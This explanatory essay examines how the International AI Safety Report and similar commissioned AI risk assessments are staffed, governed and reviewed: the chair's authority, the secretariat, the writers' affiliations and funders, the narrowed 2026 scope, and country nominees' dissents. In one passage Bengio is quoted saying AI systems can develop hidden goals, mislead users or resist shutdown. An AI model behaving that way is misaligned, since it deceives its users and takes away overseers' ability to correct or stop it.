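# Who writes and reviews government-commissioned reports on AI risk

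## The roles in a commissioned assessment and the meanings of independence

A commissioned assessment is a report on the state of the evidence that a government or international body asks outside experts to write. The experts review existing research, judge how far to trust it, and tell officials where the evidence is firm and where specialists still disagree. They usually run no new experiments. Climate policy has relied on such reports since the late 1980s. The best known on advanced AI is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The United Nations has since set up its own panel, whose 40 members released their first assessment on 1 July 2026, as Finlay (2026) noted in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

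The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Environmental assessment* describes the task as applying "the judgement of experts to existing knowledge". The choice of experts matters because the work relies on their judgement. *How can evidence best inform policy?*, from the Academy of Medical Sciences, explains that evidence synthesis ranges from a rapid summary in an emergency to a full systematic review. Researchers doing a systematic review fix their search terms and inclusion rules before they start, so another team could repeat the work and find much the same studies. An assessment of AI risk rarely works like that. The literature is new and uneven, and the experts have to decide source by source what to believe, so a different group might decide differently.

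### Why governments do not just read the studies

An official who reads only one study in this field can be badly misled, and come away reassured or alarmed without good reason. For example, researchers have run several experiments on whether AI models help untrained people with steps towards a biological weapon, comparing volunteers who have a model with volunteers who have only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments found small effects or none, while a later one by the developer Anthropic found substantial help on stand-in tasks. The earlier experiments had few participants, and the models had improved by the time of the later one.

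Officials also receive evidence from people who want a particular outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the public comments that reach US federal agencies, distinguishes issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the choice towards a policy they favour, from honest brokers, who bring evidence that widens the range of options. A government that commissions an assessment is in effect trying to hire honest brokers.

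Governments also have a diplomatic reason to commission assessments. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a shared scientific understanding preceded progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee it. A committee of the US National Academies, whose experts advise the federal government, reviewed three decades of environmental assessments in *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*. Some, such as the work of a panel on ozone trends, had put a problem on the political agenda. An assessment can also settle a scientific question that has deadlocked a policy debate, but only where the science can support a clear answer. For many AI risks it cannot yet, so assessors spend much of their time describing uncertainty, which leaves them a lot of room for judgement.

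### Who can decide what

The same handful of roles recurs from one assessment to the next, with varying powers.

| Role | Who fills it | Power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The government or international body that asks for the report | Sets the mandate, budget and deadline, and often picks the chair |
| Chair | A senior expert, sometimes two or more | In some designs settles the detailed scope, the choice of writers and the final wording; in others mainly runs the meetings |
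| Writing group | Researchers whom the chair or commissioner appoints | Chooses which studies to cite and drafts the findings |
| Country nominee | A person whom a government puts forward | As an adviser, comments on drafts and may have a right to record disagreement; as an author, has a writer's powers |
| Senior adviser | A prominent expert whom the chair invites | Gives direction and advice, with no vote on the text |
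| Outside reviewer | A company, a civil society group or an individual expert | Comments on a draft; the writers may reject the comments |
| Secretariat | Staff, often civil servants | Recruits contributors, runs meetings, collates comments and coordinates edits, with no formal say over findings |

To understand how any assessment is designed, one needs to know who can overrule whom, and the titles of the roles are a poor guide to this. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say on scope, writers and wording under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates must agree on each sentence of the summary for policymakers. The US National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* holds that experts should keep a veto over the scientific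 content of any text that governments review.

A country's nominee may serve in a personal capacity, giving her own judgement, or speak for the government that sent her. This distinction can affect who is reviewed for conflicts of interest. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that at least three federal agencies appointed most or all of their committee members as "representatives" of some group, even when the agencies wanted advice on the government's behalf. Representatives were exempt from conflict-of-interest review because their allegiances were assumed to be known.

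The secretariat's staff have no formal say over findings, but they suggest names to the chair and pass on reviewers' comments. If they present an objection as one line in a long table, it probably gets less attention than it would at full length.

### Independent of whom?

People who publish assessments often call them independent. The word can mean independent of the government that commissions the report, of the companies whose products the experts assess, or of other reports on the same question. An assessment can be very independent in one of these senses and much less so in another.

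One meaning of independence is freedom from undue influence by the commissioning government. The National Academy of Sciences, in its *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024), promises full autonomy in developing and communicating advice, without undue influence from sponsors or donors. US law on federal advisory committees, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence "by the appointing authority or by any special interest". But the National Academies committee warns that the answers may be of no use to the commissioner if it has no hand in framing the questions, and that outsiders stop believing the answers if they think it controls the process. The usual compromise is for governments to ask the questions and experts to answer them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific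 consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the climate panel this way: governments are deeply involved in choosing the experts and the scope, and the scientists then work independently. I don't think this division is clean, because whoever picks the question and the experts has already shaped much of the answer.

Independence from companies concerns both the people involved in an assessment and the evidence they use. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that industry has a motive to obstruct or distort research on its products' harms, because that research can lead to regulation that reduces profits. Disclosure norms in technology research are also lenient. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a policy paper that did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice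 president of AI research.

Keeping company employees off the panel solves only part of this problem. Companies own much of the newest data on AI capabilities, and Pouget and colleagues expect commercial and legal concerns to influence what they share. A writing group of only academics can therefore still base a chapter on company documents. Bengio and colleagues mark such references with an asterisk, which at least lets readers count them. One argument for including insiders is that they may know which company results deserve distrust. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that developers have strong incentives to play down their systems' risks, and saw no easy way to shield an assessment body from that pressure without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

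Separateness from other reports gets much less discussion, but it determines how strongly agreement between two reports supports their conclusions. Suppose each of two panels has a one-in-five chance of misjudging some risk. Both will make the mistake one time in 25 if they work separately, but one time in five if the same people write both reports from the same sources. In the second case, the extra report only appears to confirm the first. Real pairs of reports fall somewhere in between. Pouget and colleagues favoured two international reports on AI and listed shared advisers, experts or staff among the promising ways to coordinate them. They also warned that pressure to harmonise findings could damage the more independent report.

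### One finding, four decisions

The choice of members can change a report's scope, the evidence it includes, the weight and wording of its findings, and how dissent is recorded. In an invented example, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) recruits 60 people with no laboratory training. It gives them a harmless task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the company's new model. Graders score the plans out of 100, and the average is 34 without the model and 51 with it. The company posts the result on its website, withholds the details of the task for security reasons, and does not submit the study to a journal.

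Whether the result belongs in an assessment depends on the assessment's scope. It fits a mandate on the risks of advanced AI, but probably not one on AI and economic development. Countries that fear missing out on the technology more than they fear its misuse have reason to push for a different list of topics, and their nominees may do so. Scope also changes between editions. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept misuse by novices but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, so even a solid new finding on any of those would have had no section to go in.

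Next the writers decide whether to use the evidence at all. If they accept only peer-reviewed work, they have to exclude the company's test. The UK government rules allow sources without peer review if they are "high-quality", so somebody has to decide whether a web page with its methods withheld qualifies. A university biologist might insist on seeing the protocol. A former employee of the company might vouch for the testers, or might know that they cut corners. If the writers leave the test out, they lose the newest evidence on the question, but if they include it, they rely on a number that nobody outside the company can check.

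If the writers include the company's experiment, they can describe it in several ways. They could write that AI models now give novices substantial help with dangerous laboratory work, that one company reported a gain of 17 points on a stand-in task and no outside group has repeated the test, or that the evidence on novices is mixed. Each version is defensible, but an official would take something different from each. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, also varies in how it presents the evidence. Its chapter on biological risks refers to "substantial assistance" in the recent experiment, under a heading that describes the evidence of real-world effects as mixed. Its executive summary omits the experiment and reports that developers "could not exclude the possibility" of their models helping novices. This means only that the companies could not rule out such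 help, and it gives no information about the size of the effect.

The last issue is dissent. Suppose the writers choose the strong sentence, and a country nominee with laboratory experience thinks it goes too far. Some rules let her put her objection in a footnote or an appendix. Without such a rule, she can give way or resign, and if she gives way, the report will look unanimous. Where footnotes are allowed, writers who want to avoid one may soften the sentence until nobody objects. A report without recorded dissent may therefore reflect real agreement, or only wording bland enough to avoid objections.

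### Why an effect of membership is hard to prove

Suppose the published report gives little weight to the company's test, and two of its writers turn out to own shares in AI companies. These facts alone would not show that the shares influenced the report, because nobody can repeat the assessment with two other writers to see what they would have said.

Commissioners also choose members to fit the mandate. At the National Academies, staff and sponsors first agree on a "statement of task", which then determines what expertise and balance of views the committee needs, according to a description that the US environmental regulator included in an appendix (EPA 2016). A government worried about biological weapons will write a mandate about them and appoint people who study them. If the report then dwells on the subject, the specialists may have steered it there, or they may have done what the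 government asked. Financial ties create the same uncertainty, because the people with ties to AI companies are often the people who know the systems best.

Comparing a draft with the final text can show which sentences changed after whose comments. This is about as close as an outsider can get to observing influence, but it misses whatever the writers left out of the draft because they expected objections, and a change that looks like a concession may be due to a new study. Often the documents are not available. The National Academies state in *Principles and practices that guide our work* that drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication.

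Another approach is to compare two bodies with different members that answered the same question. The comparison is most informative when both had the same studies but interpreted them differently. The bodies usually have different mandates and deadlines too, and they sometimes share members.

Votes give the clearest comparison between committee members with and without financial ties. Both groups have read the same papers and answer the same question on the same day, so neither the mandate nor the evidence can explain a gap between them. Researchers have made this comparison for committees that advise on medicines. They can't make it for the International AI Safety Report, because its chair settles disputed wording without a vote.

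The closest equivalent for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 227 whose type of employer was recorded, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. With nine people, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, so only a very large difference between company employees and other experts would be detectable. Even a larger sample would not show whether working for a company had changed people's judgement or the company had hired people who already thought that way.

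## The International AI Safety Report: the chair and the writers

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the science of frontier AI. Britain, as host, chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK government announced the choice in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), and wrote in its summary of the summit that its science department had commissioned him. The rules on what the chair could do came three months later.

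### What the chair may decide

The UK government published 33 numbered principles and procedures for the report on 1 February 2024. They give the chair the final say on scope, writers and wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers and runs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel, a body of people nominated by countries and organisations. Panel members cannot block a sentence, but they can have a disagreement printed.

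Several of the principles limit the chair in theory. He should draw on experts with a range of views, weigh the evidence impartially, explain where and why experts disagree, and make no policy recommendations. But he also decides whether a draft meets those standards, and the document has no procedure for appealing his decisions or replacing him. Britain can influence him mainly by deciding whether to reappoint him. On the web page for the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials confirmed him as chair for one more year.

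Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the UK government had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. The government later described them as agreed by the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. Both accounts could be true if the government drafted the procedures and the panel, made up of the countries' nominees, accepted them afterwards.

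The best argument for giving one person so much power is speed. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the UN's climate panel as his inspiration, but Pouget and colleagues estimate that the panel typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, a full one in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026. Delegates from 30 governments could hardly have agreed on every sentence at that pace. The drawback is that the report depends heavily on the judgement of Bengio and the people he selects.

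### Whether the rules changed for 2026

The UK government wrote the detailed procedures for the first report only, and paragraph 14 calls for a review and update before any further one. The procedures are on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which has a log of changes. In October 2025, less than four months before the second edition came out, the log listed only one change since the original publication, a new list of panel members dated 4 July 2025. If anyone had revised the procedures by then, they had not posted the new version on that page.

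The second edition describes the chain of authority a little differently. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, whereas the 2024 rules reserve the final decision for the chair. Their disclaimer still gives the chair "ultimate responsibility", in almost the same words as the rules. Probably the practice did not change, and the new phrase is meant to reassure readers that governments and companies did not control the text. The team has no voting procedure, so somebody has to settle its disputes, and only the chair has ever had that power on paper.

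According to the same disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. That is reasonable for a summary of other people's research. It also means that a reader who doubts a sentence cannot find out which contributors believe it.

### The secretariat

The secretariat helps Bengio find the 33 writers. Under the 2024 rules, it handles recruitment, advises him on the composition of the group, meets him regularly and helps make the text suitable for officials. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists eight secretariat staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and two from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The 2026 report lists nine and five.

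The UK government described the 2025 edition as free of any industry or government influence over the content. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because government employees suggested writers and coordinated edits. It may well be true in the narrower sense that no minister or official dictated a finding, and there is no public evidence that one did. The British institute also has a stake in the subject, because it tests frontier models before and after release, and the report's chapter on risk management covers that kind of testing. The institute's director, Adam Beaumont, praised the secretariat's work and then described the institute's testing tools at a panel discussion on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

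Mila is Bengio's own institute, and the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), lists him as its scientific adviser. So the staff who advise him on whom to appoint work either for the government that commissioned him or for an institute where he holds a post. They are badly placed to act as a check on him, though their advice may be excellent.

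### Thirty-three writers

Publicity for the report usually mentions more than 100 experts, a number that includes the countries' nominees and the senior advisers. The 2026 edition names 33 people as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of the writing group. The breakdown below uses the affiliation printed beside each name.

| Printed affiliation | Lead, chapter and core writers | Rest of the writing group | Total |
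|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Research institute | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Nonprofit or similar research organisation | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Government agency | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Academics hold 18 of the 33 posts and six of the nine senior writing posts. The one government employee works at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public research funder. Nearly all the institutions are in North America or Europe. The clearest exception is Concordia AI, in Beijing.

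The 24 senior advisers are even more academic. Twenty are at universities or research institutes, and the other four are at the AI Collaborative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the engineering association IEEE and the research programme Responsible AI UK. Several, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are far better known than the writers they advise.

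The count leaves out Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a nonprofit, and the researcher Sören Mindermann, who may both have had considerable influence. They advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and stayed on as consultants. The second of the two autumn updates (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists both as interim leads for the 2026 report. It describes Mindermann as independent, but the report itself, published three months later, gives his affiliation as Mila.

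A printed affiliation gives a person's current employer but no earlier ones. Hinton is listed under the University of Toronto, for example, but he worked at Google until 2023. The table includes no frontier developers because no writer gave one as an employer when the list went to press. Writers could still have worked for a developer in the past, done consulting work for one or held shares in one.

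### Funding and undeclared interests

The writers' affiliations also don't show who funds the nonprofits. Most of the twelve nonprofit writers work for organisations devoted to advanced AI or extreme risks, such as Forethought, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The obvious exceptions are Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, which are general policy think tanks. *Doom Inc*, a critical article in the Canadian business outlet The Logic, portrays the campaign to make people fear AI as a well-funded global movement. Its reporter asked for comment from Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has made grants to Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each of which employs one of the writers.

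A grant of this kind is weak evidence of bias, because foundations look for people who already share their concerns and the money may have changed nobody's mind. The bigger problem is that sharing a funder makes the writers less independent of each other. If one foundation chose to fund two nonprofits, the views of a writer from each probably count for somewhat less than two separate judgements. How much less depends on the share of each nonprofit's budget that the foundation covers, and the report's contributor list has no information about donors.

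Principle 7 of the 2024 rules already called for transparency about sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Bengio and colleagues are reasonably transparent about sources, since they mark company documents with asterisks. They also publish each contributor's name and affiliation. However, the table of contents of the 2026 edition lists no declaration of interests, and the contributor pages contain nothing about shareholdings, consulting, grants or previous employers. The secretariat may hold such declarations privately, but readers would be unable to check them.

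The first version, the UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was more informative about its senior advisers' job changes. Its list of advisers notes that Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology contributed before she took up a role at Meta, and a similar note records Paul Christiano's move to the US AI Safety Institute. Each note takes up one line. Another line about former employers and main funders would do much to meet principle 7, with no obvious drawback.

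### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. Removing them is the clearest case, among all the decisions behind the report, of someone deciding which evidence was relevant. It excluded whole bodies of research at once without judging their quality.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on emerging risks, their term for risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. One is that a careful synthesis helps most where scientific understanding is thinnest. But they kept some topics on which they describe the evidence as robust, including harms from AI-generated media, and they do not argue in their introduction that the science of bias or environmental effects is any more settled. They also cite the emphasis on frontier dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. As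 they acknowledge, the declaration also recognises human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it would have supported a broad report equally well.

Their other main reason is that they expected the UN's scientific panel on AI to consider the broader concerns. The panel had published nothing when they wrote this. Its first assessment appeared five months later, and Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises it for focusing on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and giving much less attention to structural inequalities and the harms of existing systems. If that criticism is right, neither report fully covers the topics that Bengio's team left to the panel.

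These points don't make the narrowing a mistake, since a team with a year to cover a fast-moving field has to leave things out. Pouget and colleagues listed the interim report's narrow scope among its limitations, but still recommended an annual report on advanced AI alone, alongside a broad UN process. They also foresaw the objection that readers could take a narrow scope as a claim that the risks it covers matter most. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, makes a related complaint about the wider debate. It thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while models already in use urgently need governance.

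The stated reasons allow for the narrow scope but don't require it, so it matters who chose it. Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the scope. In his foreword, Bengio mentions "extensive consultation" but doesn't name the people consulted. The decision probably took shape during the planning phase, which ended in July 2025. Privitera and Mindermann were advising him at the time, and most of the new edition had not yet been written. A record of who argued for which topics would be especially useful here, because readers can't compare drafts of a chapter that was never written.

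The change also affected who took part. According to the MIT Media Lab's notice *International AI Safety Report*, the lab's researcher Tobin South led the sections on privacy in 2025, and his colleague Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. Neither is among the 33 writers of 2026, though South appears in a long list of informal reviewers. The choice of topics may have determined the choice of writers, whereas critics of expert panels usually suspect the reverse. A privacy researcher who is no longer among the writers cannot argue, as one of them, for bringing privacy back in the next edition.

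Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and former White House science official, thinks its scope is still broad. She said at the Digital Watch session that she stays involved because the report, under Bengio, covers more than catastrophe. She mentioned the sections on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own informed choices. As a contributor, she is not neutral, but she is right that the report covers these topics, which fill 12 of the 51 pages on risks.

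### Whether the report leans towards its chair's views

Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control. He is also scientific director of LawZero, an organisation whose research rests on that concern. He told Fortune (2026) that systems trained to pursue objectives can develop hidden ones, mislead their users or resist being shut down, and that he wants to build a core model with no goals of its own. If the report concluded that loss of control was unlikely, LawZero would have a weaker case for existing. Bengio therefore has an intellectual stake in the chapter on that risk, and as chair he has the final say over its wording.

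Bengio tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he spoke as a researcher, not as chair, when he said that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest and expressed doubts about whether researchers will solve alignment in time. Keeping the roles separate isn't always easy. In the same interview, when discussing the report's findings, he said that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is close to the kind of advice the report has to avoid.

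At the February 2026 session, he brought up the report's rigour while answering a question about something else. He said that everyone is biased, himself included, and that scientists need a group whose members catch each other's overstatements. That is reasonable, but a group can only correct biases that its members do not share. If most of the writers had come from the same circle of AI safety organisations, they would tend to miss the same errors. His argument therefore depends on whether people who disagree with him took part and had any effect.

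Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, have both contributed to the International AI Safety Report series. Kapoor led the 2025 report's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). He argued there that such models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do with existing technology. His example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help someone make a bioweapon, using information that turned out to be on Wikipedia as well. Kapoor told Ali that the report's value lay in showing consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions". He is also in the 2026 writing group, and Narayanan has been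 a senior adviser since the interim report.

Their continued participation is evidence that sceptics found the process tolerable, since either could have left. It is weaker evidence that they changed the text, because a senior adviser only advises, and leading a section on open models gives nobody authority over the section on loss of control. The list is also uneven at the extremes. Hinton and Russell, who share Bengio's alarm, are senior advisers, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has ridiculed such fears, is not. Whether Bengio invited him is not public.

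Kapoor's argument has had mixed success. The 2026 edition relies on experiments that test marginal risk by comparing volunteers who have a model with volunteers who have only the internet. But the executive summary's paragraph on open models makes no such comparison. Bengio and colleagues mention the benefits for research and commerce, then warn that developers cannot recall these models and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. This is all true, but a sceptic would want to know how much risk open models add to that already posed by search engines and existing software.

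The wording on loss of control is the most direct test of whether the chair's views prevailed. In 2024 the UK government summarised the interim report as saying that experts disagreed about the risk of humanity losing control of AI with catastrophic results. The 2026 executive summary instead states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Many worried researchers would have hedged the first claim, but Bengio let it stand. On the other hand, the paragraph no longer mentions that experts disagree, although the one on jobs describes two camps of economists. Under Principle 8, the report should acknowledge disagreements, and experts still disagreed about loss of control.

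The International AI Safety Report treats forecasts of progress more evenly. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they include four OECD scenarios, the first of which is stagnation. They assign no probabilities to the three paths in the executive summary, so readers can find support there for whichever path they favor.

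The order of clauses could create a subtler tilt. The summary of manipulation says that real-world use is not yet widespread but may increase. On employment, the report finds no overall effect so far, but signs of falling demand for some early-career workers. The sentence on loss of control follows the same pattern. All three begin with the reassuring fact and follow it with a qualification that points towards more risk. A critic could call this a habit of alarm, but it may equally be the correct way to describe a technology that keeps improving. Which reading people choose depends mostly on how fast they expect AI to advance, which was the original disagreement.

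The space given to each topic is easier to measure. Loss of control, the chair's main concern, has eight pages, the most of any of the eight risks, even though current systems cannot yet pose it, according to the report. But four other risks have seven pages each. If his views tilted the 2026 edition, they probably did so more through the earlier choice of which risks to cover than through the length or wording of particular sections.

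## The International AI Safety Report: the experts nominated by countries

Nearly everyone who writes the International AI Safety Report works at a university, research institute or nonprofit. Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. As chair, Bengio can overrule any panel member, though he cannot choose who sits on the panel.

### Who gets a seat

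Under the UK government's 2024 rules, each nation present at the Bletchley Park summit nominates one person, and so does the United Nations. Thirty countries and the EU qualified, which made 32 seats including the UN's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had joined by January 2025, bringing the total to 33.

Each government picks its own nominee. The rules set no qualifications, so a nominee need not be a scientist. The rules also don't specify whether nominees serve in a personal capacity or speak for their governments.

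Seats on the panel are based on the guest list for a two-day meeting in 2023. The rules call for a review of the membership after each AI safety summit, but in July 2025 the panel still drew on the same 30 countries. Africa had three seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and so did Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico), while South Africa and Argentina had none.

The panel must meet at least twice during the work on each report. Bengio's foreword to the interim report, which the UK government published in 2024, thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel as one of several groups that review a consolidated draft, along with the senior advisers and the reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopt feedback "where appropriate".

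Nominees, unlike outside reviewers, have the right to disagree in print. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can ask for their view to be noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not limit the note's length or specify who writes it. They give no similar right to the writers or the senior advisers, who may know the evidence better.

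### Thirty-one names

The July 2025 update of the panel list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page had 31 names. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. The table sorts the nominees by the post listed beside each name.

| Post | Number | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Official or adviser of a national government | 16 | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States |
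| Official of an international body | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Academic | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Head or deputy head of a research or innovation body | 5 | Germany, Indonesia, Ireland, Rwanda, Spain |
| Company executive | 2 | Japan, Mexico |

A few of these placements are debatable. The Dutch nominee is a research fellow at a council that advises the government, and Ireland's was deputy head of Research Ireland, a state research funder, so he could count as an official. The entry for South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee repeats the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* places him at Seoul National University, and the table counts him as an academic.

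Officials and government advisers hold 19 of the 31 filled seats, whereas only one of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition works for a government agency. Their positions vary widely. Canada, New Zealand and Britain sent science advisers, the UN sent an under-secretary-general, and the United Arab Emirates sent an associate project manager. Britain's nominee, Chris Johnson, is chief scientific adviser in the department that commissioned the report. He formally has no more power than the other nominees, although the department could already reach the chair without him.

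The two executives are Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and José Ramón López Portillo, the managing director of LobsterTel. Neither company is a frontier developer, so their commercial stake in the findings is probably modest. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that his team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". Yet the report's contributor pages list Kitano, López Portillo (then at Q Element) and the Philippines' nominee, Dominic Ligot of the data company CirroLytix. Bengio may have meant companies that submit comments in their own name. Even so, the rules give the chair no power to refuse a nominee, so a government can give a seat to a company executive whom the chair would have kept out.

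The membership also changes during the work. The author list of the 2026 edition has 32 nominees, 28 of whom were on the July list. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) confirms that Liming Zhu took the Australian seat. He is research director at Data61, part of the national science agency. The other newcomers, Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, must have filled the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines, since no others were open. All four joined at the end of the planning phase or later, so they probably had little say over the scope.

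### What a scientist and a lawyer can each contribute

China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has been on the panel since it began. The American nominee in July 2025 was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department who handles AI and technology. She replaced Saif Khan, who was from the same department.

Suppose a draft states that AI models give novices substantial help with dangerous laboratory work. Zeng could ask how many volunteers took part and whether the graders knew which of them had used a model. He might also know of Chinese research that the writers had missed. Warren would be better placed to ask how a regulator or a court might read the word "substantial". Lawyers are also good at spotting terms with more than one official meaning. For example, the 2026 edition uses "systemic risks" in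 a different sense from the EU's AI Act, as its glossary notes. A computer scientist could easily miss this difference, and an official in Brussels who missed it would misread a whole chapter.

It is harder to judge their independence from their job titles. Zeng works for a state academy, and he may have as much reason as any lawyer to avoid embarrassing his government. Warren probably had a better idea of what her government would accept. Her comments could therefore have given Bengio useful early warning of objections, or they could have been a way to put political pressure on him. Neither nominee's comments are public.

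Nominees can also pass a draft to people who know more than they do. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee until 2025, acted as a conduit for his country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). He named three of them: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. Ireland's comments therefore drew on more technical expertise than his name on the list would suggest. Warren could have done the same, since the Commerce Department houses the federal centre that tests frontier models. But readers see only one name per country, so they cannot find out who wrote the comments or what interests those people had.

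### The dissents in print

The 2024 interim report has an appendix called "Differing views", which contains two notes, both from Seoighe. In the first, he called the report's general tone "excessively negative". The report did say that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought readers could still come away believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, along with the regulations that could limit the harm. He also considered it a significant omission that the report did not deal with human rights assessments before companies deploy a system.

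Neither note contains an objection to a particular finding, so readers can't tell from them whether any nominee doubted the evidence on biological weapons or loss of control. Both notes are also in reported speech, so it is unclear whether the wording is Seoighe's or the secretariat's.

The second note may have had some effect. Seoighe told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights and that the British team had dealt with this in later versions. Leavy, one of the experts he had consulted, became a senior adviser to the 2025 edition. But Bengio had already promised a more comprehensive report in his note to the interim edition, so the writers might have broadened it anyway. Any effect may also have been short-lived, because the 2026 edition left broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments.

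The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section on differing views, but the rules also allow footnotes, so objections could still appear there. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026 they acknowledged differences over how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become, but reported "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. They did not link any view to a person or a country in either statement.

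The appendix may be missing because Bengio changed the text until the objectors were satisfied, which is how the process ought to work. Some nominees may have dropped objections because a civil servant who signs one may need permission from her superiors and could appear to be stating her government's position. Seoighe, a research funder passing on the concerns of academics, had less to lose. The right to a printed note may also have lapsed with the first report's procedures, but officials still described it on the *International AI Safety Report* page in July 2025, when work on the second edition was well under way.

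The rules do not require panel members to approve the text, so the missing appendix is not evidence that they endorsed every sentence.

### How the United States dropped off the list

The United States had a nominee for the interim report and for the 2025 edition, and Warren was on the list in July 2025. The second of the two updates, published that November with support from the UK government as host of the secretariat, still described a panel from 30 countries. By February 2026 the panel represented 29 countries, according to the abstract by Bengio and colleagues, and no American nominee was among the authors.

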